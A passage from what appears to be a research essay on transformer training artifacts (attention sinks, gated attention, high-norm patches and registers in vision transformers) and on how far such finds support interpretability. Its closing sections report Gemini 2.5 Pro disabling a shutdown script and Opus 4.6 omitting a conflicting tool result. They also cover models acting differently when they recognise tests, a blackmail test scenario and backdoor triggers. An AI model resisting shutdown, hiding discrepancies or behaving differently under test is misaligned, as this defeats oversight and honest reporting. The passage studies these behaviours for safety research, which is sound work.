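| gpt-oss | A learned constant for each head, s = b |
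| Gated attention | A separate gate calculated from the current token |

Here q is the current token's query, k₁ and k* are the keys of the first token and the learned one, and d is the number of dimensions per head. In the first two designs, the sink's value vector is small but nonzero.

Xiao and colleagues tested the dedicated sink token, which resembles the register tokens used in vision models. They also tested a proposal by Evan Miller from 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of softmax:

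weightᵢ = eˣⁱ / (1 + eˣ¹ + eˣ² + … + eˣⁿ)

The weights can now add up to less than 1, as if there were an extra token whose key and value are both zero. They trained three models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity while keeping different numbers of initial tokens in the cache:

| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Softmax with 1 added | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
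| Dedicated sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a sink token needed only that token as a sink, and it did about as well as the standard model on seven benchmarks. Removing the sink degraded its performance more than it degraded the standard model's. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator worked less well, because that model still used several initial tokens.

One possible reason is that the added 1 is too small for long texts. If 100 irrelevant tokens all have a score of −5, their exponentials add up to about 0.67, so they still get 40% of the attention. A head would have to push every score even lower to switch itself off. If the extra term were e⁵ instead of 1, the irrelevant tokens would get less than 0.5%.

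A learned bias makes this possible. In gpt-oss, OpenAI gave each head its own number b in the denominator:

weightᵢ = eˣⁱ / (eᵇ + eˣ¹ + eˣ² + … + eˣⁿ)

The model card compares the design to Miller's proposal and to attention sinks, and says its purpose is to let a head "pay no attention to any tokens". It reports no comparison with a model that lacks the bias, so the bias's effect on loss or stability is unknown. The bias may be especially useful in gpt-oss because half of the layers can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In a longer text, the heads in those layers can't reach the first token, so without the bias they would need another sink. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the design.

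Bondarenko and colleagues tried to make exact zeros possible by stretching the softmax weights slightly and cutting off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

weightᵢ = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x)ᵢ + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every weight below about 2.9% becomes zero and stops receiving a gradient, so training no longer pushes the gap in scores wider. When the researchers stored BERT's weights and activations in 8 bits, clipping kept its perplexity at 4.55, compared with 1,294 for standard softmax. But in a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a model that predicts the next token, clipping raised the 8-bit perplexity from 21.2 to 37.2. The researchers had no explanation for this increase.

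### Gated attention

Their second proposal, a gate for each head, worked in both models. In the small OPT model, it lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 21.2 to 16.0, close to the 15.6 it had before quantization. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate lowered it from 990 to 30, still far above the original 12.2.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the idea at a larger scale at Alibaba's Qwen team. They compared more than 30 variants, mostly in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. The best design puts a gate directly after the attention calculation:

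Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Y is the output of the attention heads, X is the current token's normalized vector and W is a learned matrix. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(−4) is about 0.02, which almost switches off that part of the output. After training, the average gate value was only 0.12, so the gates blocked most of the heads' output.

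| Variant | Attention on the first token | Average peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One gate per dimension | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Removing the sinks doesn't seem to be the main reason for the better perplexity. Gates shared by all heads left 30% of the attention on the first token and still achieved about 85% of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that processes the heads' output act like a single, more limited matrix. A non-linear step between them lets the model compute more. Consistent with this, just normalizing each head's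 output lowered perplexity to 5.847. Extra parameters explain only a small part of the gain. A standard model with the same 201 million additional parameters, used for more heads, reached 5.953, and one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

The effect on stability was larger. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised the standard design's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, but the gated model's only from 7.29 to 7.33. In a longer run on a trillion tokens, training at a high learning rate failed without the gate, while the gated model reached its best result. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors during training. Consistent with this explanation, adding a second normalization at the end of each block also prevented the damage from the higher learning rate in the 48-layer model, though it hardly improved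 the result.

Gating helped most when the researchers stretched a model's context beyond the length it was trained on. They first trained two models on texts of 32,000 tokens, and both scored about the same on RULER, a test of long-context abilities. They then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how the model encodes positions:

| Text length | Standard | Gated |
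|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before the extension | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000, after the extension | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Qiu and colleagues hypothesize, but haven't tested, that the new position encoding disturbs the finely adjusted scores between queries and keys that a sink depends on, while a gate depends only on the current token's vector. Performance was equal before the extension, which suggests that sinks do little harm at the text lengths a model was trained for.

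The gates add less than 2% to the running time. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models and described them as the first without attention sinks.

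## High-norm patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a vector. It then processes these vectors as tokens, usually together with a class token that summarizes the whole image. In 2023, researchers at Meta found that in many of these models, a few patches have vectors whose norm, or length, is about ten times that of the rest. They prevented this by adding a few extra tokens to the input.

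### Spots in the attention maps

The discovery began with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects in images without labelled examples by comparing a model's patch vectors. LOST worked well with Meta's DINO model but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did well on other tasks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models' attention maps, which show how much attention the class token gives to each patch. DINO's maps highlighted the main object, while DINOv2's also had bright spots scattered over the background. Similar spots appeared in the maps of DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

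The spots were patches with unusually large norms at the model's output. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, or about six in an image of 256 patches. The high-norm patches were usually in uniform areas such as the sky. Before the first layer, they were very similar to their four neighbours, so the model could discard their content without losing much.

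High-norm patches also appeared more often at some image positions than at others. In the original DINOv2, these positions formed vertical stripes, and at some of them the rate exceeded 20%. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank a grid of position vectors from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without antialiasing, a smoothing step that prevents such patterns. Adding antialiasing removed the stripes but not the high-norm patches.

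In DINOv2, the high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had high-norm patches in smaller models too, so size can't be the whole explanation. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and found that norms were higher in OpenCLIP's base model than in its much larger "huge" version. Neither group could determine which part of training causes the high norms.

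### What the patches contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on individual patch vectors from DINOv2 to find out what information high-norm patches hold. The models identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from normal patches, but only 22.8% of the time from high-norm patches. They also reconstructed the original pixels less accurately from high-norm patches, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4 for normal patches.

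The result was the opposite when the linear model had to classify the whole image from a single token:

| Token | ImageNet (1,000 categories) | Aircraft types | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Normal patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |

A small piece of background doesn't show an aircraft's type, so the high-norm patches must have received information from the rest of the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve global information.

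Baxevanakis and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2 and, for classification, in smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. It did not hold in PVT, a model that gradually lowers the resolution of the image. There, high-norm patches were worse than normal ones for classification, but their position could be predicted perfectly from them.

### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues added learned tokens, called registers, to the input so that the model could store global information without overwriting parts of the image. Registers have the same starting values for every image, take part in every layer, and are dropped at the end. Earlier work had used similar memory tokens for translation.

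The researchers trained each model with and without four registers. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The object discovery score is the share of images in which LOST locates an object correctly on VOC 2007, a standard test.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery |
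|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8% | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7% |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7% | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8% |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1% | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1% |

Adding registers removed the high-norm patches in all three models and made the attention maps smooth. Object discovery improved greatly in DINOv2 and DeiT-III, though DINOv2 still did not reach the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. Segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on accurate information about each patch, improved much less. One register was enough to remove the spots from the attention maps, and four increased computation by less than 2%.

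OpenCLIP's object discovery got slightly worse with registers. For this model, LOST used the value vectors from the attention blocks, which showed no spots even without registers, although the high-norm patches were visible in the keys and queries. Attention sinks in language models also combine high attention with small value vectors.

### Global memory or a constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named massive activations in language models, proposed a different explanation in 2024. They found similar activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, with a few huge values in fixed dimensions of seemingly random patches. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero reduced accuracy considerably, but setting them to their averages barely reduced it. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the huge values appeared only in the third of the four registers, which also received most of the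 class token's attention.

They then replaced every register's vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. The registers could no longer carry any information about the current image, but ImageNet accuracy hardly changed:

| DINOv2 with registers | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Registers fixed at their averages | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

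Registers therefore seem to act as constant biases in attention, at least for classification. Sun, Chen and colleagues reported only classification accuracy for this test, so the content of the registers could still matter for segmentation or depth estimation. The result is compatible with the tests on individual tokens, which show that the tokens contain global information but not that the model uses it later.

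The registers' content is useful outside the model. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained decoders to rebuild images from DINOv2's output. Adding the registers to all the patches lowered FID, a measure of the difference between real and reconstructed images, from 0.521 to 0.472. When they kept an image's patches but gradually replaced its registers with those of another image, the brightness of the reconstruction moved towards that of the other image in 19 of 20 cases. The registers clearly vary with the image, and their content includes its overall colour and brightness. However, because the decoder was trained separately, the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 itself relies on this information.

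Another comparison is less informative. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports that disrupting registers changes a model's representations about 150 times as much as disrupting high-norm patches. But the experiments used DINOv2-small, a size at which neither earlier study found such patches, and counted the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms as high-norm. These were probably ordinary patches. Removing the registers' least active features also did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones (47% compared with 48%), so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what the features represent.

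### Moving the high norms without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a few hidden units in the feed-forward blocks. In OpenCLIP's base model, the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than 10 hidden units are strongly active at the affected patches. In DINOv2-large, they appear in layer 17, with fewer than 25 such units. The class token starts attending heavily to these patches immediately after the high norms appear. Massive activations in language models also come from a few feed-forward units, but usually in much earlier layers.

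High norms may start later in vision models because these models must first identify unimportant patches, while some text tokens, such as a start marker, are clearly meaningless from the beginning. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proposed this explanation and tested it by blacking out either the background or the main object. The high norms stayed almost the same without the object but not without the background, which suggests that their development depends on the background.

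Jiang and colleagues find the responsible units by averaging each unit's activation over the high-norm patches in many images and selecting the units with the highest averages. They can then move the high norms to any tokens they choose, such as a set of patches in the shape of a heart. For each selected unit, they copy its highest activation in the image to the chosen tokens and set its activation to zero everywhere else. Giving random units the same large activations does not move the high norms. The selected units, unlike random ones, have especially large output weights for a few dimensions of the residual stream.

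This intervention is strong evidence that these units determine where the high norms appear, but it doesn't explain why training produces such units.

To clean up the image, the researchers add one token that starts as all zeros and move the high norms there. They call it a test-time register. For DINOv2-large, it worked nearly as well as trained registers:

| DINOv2-large | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error | Object discovery |
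|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| Test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

In OpenCLIP, neither the added token nor trained registers had much effect on object discovery. The added token did make the attention maps better at separating objects from the background, raising their overlap with the correct regions from 34.7% to 40.0%. In DINOv2, trained registers made the maps smoother but lowered this overlap from 38.3% to 33.9%, although the share of correctly labelled pixels rose.

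A further experiment on OpenCLIP supports the idea that high-norm tokens act as biases. When Jiang and colleagues set the selected units to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from those of the test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high norms remained in any layer. A constant could therefore replace what the high-norm patches contributed to this task.

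The researchers also used the method against typographic attacks, in which misleading text on an object causes CLIP to misidentify it. Moving the high norms onto the patches containing the text lowered the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the text in the image did. This fits the finding that high-norm patches lose their local content.

The method may also explain a disagreement about DINOv2-large. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw bright spots in its attention maps that did not have high norms at the output, and concluded that the two problems are not always the same. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in this model drop again in the last layer, so some of the spots might have had high norms in earlier layers.

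### Models with registers and models without them

Meta released versions of DINOv2 with registers and used four of them in DINOv3, its successor from August 2025, which has 6.7 billion parameters. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports what happened when the developers trained the model without registers for 150,000 steps. High-norm patches appeared again, mostly in the background. The developers compared registers with an explicit attention bias, like the one Sun, Chen and colleagues had tested in GPT-2, and with value gating, which adds a learned vector to the attention output:

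| Design | Segmentation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.2 | 86.4% |
| Value gating | 52.2 | 86.3% |
| Attention bias | 52.7 | 86.5% |
| Four registers | 53.0 | 86.6% |

Registers removed all the high-norm patches, while the attention bias left a few. The effect on performance was tiny, and segmentation was slightly better with neither method. These runs were short compared with the full model's million steps, so they are weak evidence about the final benefit. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the two methods reduced high norms about equally in DINOv2, and preferred the attention bias because it gave the best overall results without extra tokens.

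DINOv3 had registers and its patch norms stayed stable, but its segmentation still got worse after about 200,000 training steps because the patch vectors became less specific to their locations. The developers added a separate training objective to prevent this. They also found outlier dimensions with large values in all patches and images. Penalizing these dimensions during training hurt performance, but removing them from the finished model made little difference.

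Some designs include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated version of the standard vision transformer, gives them their own position encoding so that they don't favour patches in particular places. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images of a scene together, adds registers to each image and uses them to exchange information between images. It keeps the registers after processing because they are useful for other tasks.

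High-norm patches still appear in widely used models without registers. Google's SigLIP 2, which many systems use to process images alongside text, has no trained registers, and *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found much more severe outliers in it than in DINOv2. One round of test-time registers left some outliers, so the researchers applied the method again to those. This reduced the outliers and improved the images from a generator trained on SigLIP 2's output. *RADIO1D* (2026) found three tokens in SigLIP 2 that can each be used to classify the whole image well, much like the high-norm patches in DINOv2.

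## How far these discoveries count as evidence for interpretability

The nine cases differ in how researchers noticed the problem, how firmly they established its cause and whether a developer acted on it.

| Case | What first revealed it | Did an experiment show the cause? | Did a developer change something because of it? | Was internal access needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's glitch tokens | Weights of related models | No, the evidence is indirect | Probably, a patch to ChatGPT | No, prompts can find them |
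| Under-trained tokens | Weights and tokenizer | Partly, through comparisons of existing models | Yes, several bug fixes | No, but it saves a lot of time |
| Chinese spam tokens | Public vocabulary list | Partly, by adding spam to a tokenizer's training text | None known | No |
| Repeated training text | Behaviour (test loss) | Yes for the higher loss, no for the role of damaged heads | None known | Only to find the damaged heads |
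| Language switching in Opus 4.6 | Behaviour | No, but researchers found matching training data | Not reported | Not shown |
| Outlier dimensions | Weights and activations | Yes, largely | Yes, in quantization software | Yes |
| Massive activations | Activations | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Attention sinks | Behaviour, then attention maps | Yes | Yes, in models and in the software that runs them | Yes |
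| High-norm patches | Poor object discovery, then attention maps | Partly, since registers remove them but their origin is unclear | Yes, registers in DINOv3 | Yes |

### Patterns across the cases

Researchers found many of these artifacts with simple statistics. They found under-trained tokens and high-norm patches by measuring vector lengths, massive activations by looking for the largest values in a layer, and attention sinks by averaging the attention on the first token. Only the language-switching case relied on a tool as complex as a second language model trained to describe activations.

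Retraining experiments established the main cause in four cases, where the same effects appear in models small enough for researchers to train many versions. No such experiment has tested the causes of GPT-3's glitch tokens or Opus 4.6's language switching, and only OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, could run one.

Some apparent defects turned out to be useful. An attention sink lets an attention head switch off, and massive activations supply a constant that some models need. The successful remedies gave the model another way to serve the same function, such as a gate or a register. Researchers couldn't tell whether the unusual values were harmful from their size alone, so they had to remove or replace them to find out.

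In four cases, researchers looked inside the model only after it had performed badly, so inspection helped to explain the failure but did not discover it. Repeated text had raised the loss, Opus 4.6 had answered in the wrong language, models had failed without their first tokens, and DINOv2 had done poorly at finding objects.

### What a discovery has to achieve

Whether such cases support interpretability depends on what the field is meant to achieve. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives 19 arguments that it could reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. For example, it could help audit models for misalignment, help developers coordinate, improve human feedback during training, and make regulation possible. These arguments don't depend on training artifacts, although tracing a fault to its cause is a modest form of auditing.

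Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, has argued that interpretability tools should meet an engineering standard by helping people solve practical problems. This standard doesn't depend on training artifacts either, but it suits them well because developers can check whether a tool helps them fix the fault.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). Over the previous year, the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress with "proxy tasks", testable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones, and it tries the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team did not need to examine any activations, because the model's written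 reasoning showed that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The post's list of useful results from interpretability includes the discovery that models plan ahead and recognise names they know facts about, but it omits glitch tokens, massive activations and attention sinks. The team is wary of very small models such as GPT-2 Small because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones. Some work on training artifacts used such models, but later studies found many of the same effects in much larger ones.

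These standards suggest that a discovery counts as evidence for interpretability if researchers needed access to the model's internals to make it, an experiment confirmed its cause, and a developer changed something as a result. Only outlier dimensions and attention sinks clearly meet all three criteria.

The criteria are arguably too strict. Prompting could eventually find every under-trained token, but ranking the embeddings first lets researchers skip 98% of the vocabulary, which is a practical benefit. If saving a lot of work and partly establishing a cause are enough, under-trained tokens and high-norm patches also count, bringing the total to four discoveries.

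### Why such cases are good evidence

Claims about training artifacts are unusually easy to check. Anyone can download GPT-J, measure the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" and ask the model to repeat it. If someone proposes a cause for an anomaly, other researchers can train a small model without that cause and see whether the anomaly disappears.

Much interpretability research has no comparable test. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components. They measured progress by how accurately a few components could reconstruct an activation. In hindsight, Nanda, Engels and colleagues think this measure was a mistake, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a better score made possible. They learned more by trying to use the components. For instance, they expected classifiers built from them to work better on unfamiliar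 data, but this was mostly false.

Adoption of registers and gates is further evidence, because they require some extra computation and a developer has little reason to include them without expecting a benefit. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, though, since developers also copy designs from one another and often change many things at once.

The cases show that looking inside models sometimes has practical value, which few critics deny. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to the critics, describes their position as the view that interpretability won't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. A handful of repaired tokenizers is too little evidence to settle whether that view is correct.

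### Failed searches

The nine explained anomalies are well known partly because the investigations succeeded, and researchers publish searches that find something more often than searches that don't. Nine successes in 20 searches would be an impressive rate of 45%, while nine in 2,000 would be 0.45%, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

A strict test of usefulness can also leave out real discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability requires extra resources but has to compete with methods that only look at a model's behaviour. The work that survives is then the work that beat those methods, even if other work produced more understanding. The account of how massive activations form might fail such a test, since no developer is known to have changed a model because of it. The same selection means that published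 successes can make interpretability look better than it is.

Some explanations may also be false, because several common interpretability methods can produce plausible ones even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A list of explained anomalies is therefore convincing only if researchers tested the explanations in some other way. They have done so by retraining models for some of the nine cases, but they have not yet independently tested the explanation for the language switching.

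Discoveries are weaker evidence for interpretability if researchers report only their successes. This is a much smaller problem when researchers examine every token or every layer and report all the results. Land and Bartolo, for example, checked 24 open models and reported the results for all of them. On one model, they also tested almost the whole vocabulary, which showed how many under-trained tokens their faster detection method had missed. The problem remains for open-ended investigations, where researchers follow up whatever looks odd and have no fixed list of things to check.

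### Finds made by engineers

Several of the key discoveries came from researchers trying to make models smaller or cheaper to run. Work on quantization showed how badly outlier dimensions damage a model in 8 bits, and linked extreme values to attention heads that learn to leave a token's representation almost unchanged. Researchers trying to save memory found that models fail when their first tokens are dropped from the cache. Meta's researchers found high-norm patches while working on computer vision. One could conclude that engineers will find such problems anyway and that a separate field of interpretability adds little.

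*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, describes a broader version of this view, in which AI is an engineering discipline that advances through concrete results and trying to understand models is a distraction. Potts thinks it's reasonable to be wary of investing too much in analysis, but he argues that even someone who would rather just improve models should hope that other people do it.

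A stronger reply is that the label doesn't matter. An engineer who plots activations to find out why a compressed model fails is doing the same thing as an interpretability researcher. Nanda, Engels and colleagues take a similar position on their own work, saying that much of it is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense and that this is the wrong thing to worry about.

The artifacts that engineers found by looking inside models are a good reason to give developers access to a model's internals and time to examine them, but they don't show that hiring more interpretability researchers would have uncovered more. Better evidence for that would be a problem that engineers could only work around until interpretability research explained it.

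Outlier dimensions come closest to counting as evidence for interpretability, though engineers were using a workaround before anyone could explain them. LLM.int8() kept these dimensions in 16 bits without explaining why they formed. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic then identified the Adam optimizer as the likely cause, and others confirmed much of this by retraining models.

### Lucky finds and methods that work on demand

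Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while trying to generate prompts, and developers can't plan for such accidents. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the best-known critique of the field, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that researchers mainly use interpretability to explain things after the fact and that it has shown little predictive power. Although his objection isn't specific to training artifacts, most of the nine cases fit it.

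Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Segerie's post, calling this the wrong way to reason about new science because major breakthroughs create possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point by asking whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small steps with a clear purpose. The history of glitch tokens partly supports both views, since nobody could have planned the discovery, but its practical value came mostly from the routine check that Land and Bartolo developed the following year.

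Goodfire's predictive data debugging, a more ambitious example of a method that works on demand, appeared in September 2026. Ai2, the developer of the open Olmo models, describes how the company used it to predict the effects of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The method estimates which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen or weaken before anyone runs the full training.

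Goodfire examined the public preference data used to train Olmo 3. Training on this data had improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when a user presented dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this increased willingness to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one didn't. It then tested targeted changes to reduce this effect.

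The method also found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. This change is as odd as the behavior glitch tokens cause, and nobody would have thought to test for it, but a systematic search found it.

Goodfire's work is a good answer to the claim that interpretability only explains things after the fact, with two reservations. The account comes from Ai2, which has an interest in promoting its open models. Ai2 also attributes the success to the public training data, intermediate model versions and training recipes, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed beyond access to the data.

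Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tools used in the language-switching case, separates these two contributions better. AI agents had to find out why a model had been trained into dozens of strange habits. The cause involved invented documents about the biases of reward models, which the researchers had added to the pretraining text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied what the agents could use:

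| Training data the agent could search | Did an NLA help? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Pretraining data only | No |

Agents that could search only the pretraining data often tried a phrase like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the fine-tuning data and mostly searched there. An NLA is therefore most useful to someone who has no access to the training data or doesn't know where to look. If the investigator has a good guess, a text search is faster and takes less compute.

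The same may be true of the language switching. A program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its answer would probably have found the faulty pairs, but someone would first have had to suspect that kind of fault, and the suspicion came from using the NLA. Nanda, Engels and colleagues take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, which they consider good for finding unexpected things but often worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for.

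### From glitches to deception

For people who worry about AI safety, the most serious objection is that a faulty token is nothing like a deceptive model. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Segerie opens a debate with the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq by arguing that detecting deception with interpretability is out of reach. Training artifacts don't contradict this, because a simple statistic can often detect them and they aren't deliberately hidden. Researchers can also confirm them against something outside the model, such as a vocabulary list or a mislabelled training example.

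Many of the changes in the table made models cheaper or more accurate rather than safer. Segerie counts this as a possible harm, since methods developed for safety can speed up the development of more capable models. Better quantization and gated attention are the kind of improvement this argument applies to.

An arithmetic test of Opus 4.6 shows why deception is harder to establish. The model had to use a tool to solve a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had altered the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was registering the discrepancy, not planning to mislead the user.

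An attribution graph supported the first half of this explanation by showing that the model had calculated an answer before using the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. But there is no record of what the model intended, whereas in the geometry problem where the same model kept writing 48, researchers could look up the wrong label.

The same methods have already produced useful evidence about whether models behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a vector that represented being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders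 did no better, so a simple calculation on the activations was enough, as it was for the training artifacts.

NLAs can also detect signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and flagged the answer if the NLA's explanation for any of them mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of the answers on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions used for comparison, both of which were about designing tests.

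Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the rate at which the NLA detected suspicion of being tested changed when it should. The rate rose when they pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every test. These checks show that the measurement responds to the right things, but not how often it is wrong. In one test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed in its answers.

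Detecting suspicion is also easier than detecting a lie by a model that is trying to avoid discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that models may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

Anthropic's plans now depend more on this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on their written reasoning is riskier. This weakens the argument that simpler methods will usually be enough, as they were for Gemini's shutdown problem.

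Lindsey also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and gives examples of models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tracing a model's Russian replies to mistranslated training data is the same kind of task, with much lower stakes. The nine cases support this part of the plan better than the part about detecting deception.

### What a fair count would record

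For a fair count, researchers would record what they were looking for, how long they planned to spend and which simpler methods they would try before they knew the results of each project. They would then publish the outcome even if they found nothing. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind already work in a way that would make this easier. They recommend setting a time limit for open-ended exploration and moving on if researchers can't find an objective test of the findings. Their own target is two weeks, which they call aggressive, and they expect the best limit to vary between researchers. A list of the projects they dropped would help show how many projects were attempted for each discovery.

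The right denominator depends on the claim:

| Claim | Successes | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection finds unknown faults | Faults that a separate test confirms | All searches, including abandoned ones |
| Inspection explains known failures | Causes that an experiment confirms | All failures that researchers tried to explain this way |
| Inspection beats simpler methods | Faults found only, or much faster, with internal access | All faults on which researchers tried both approaches |
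| Inspection detects deception | Planted deceptions found | All planted deceptions, with honest models included to measure false alarms |

A count of interpretability's successes should also separate discovery, explanation and repair, because different people often did each part. For attention sinks, efficiency researchers found the failure, several groups explained it, and model developers built alternatives into their models. Counting all of this as one success for interpretability would hide who contributed what, but interpretability should get some credit because every step after the first depended on looking inside the model.

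Two of the nine cases count as successes under the strict criteria, and four do under the looser ones. Nobody has published how many similar searches found nothing, so these figures can't yet be turned into a success rate.
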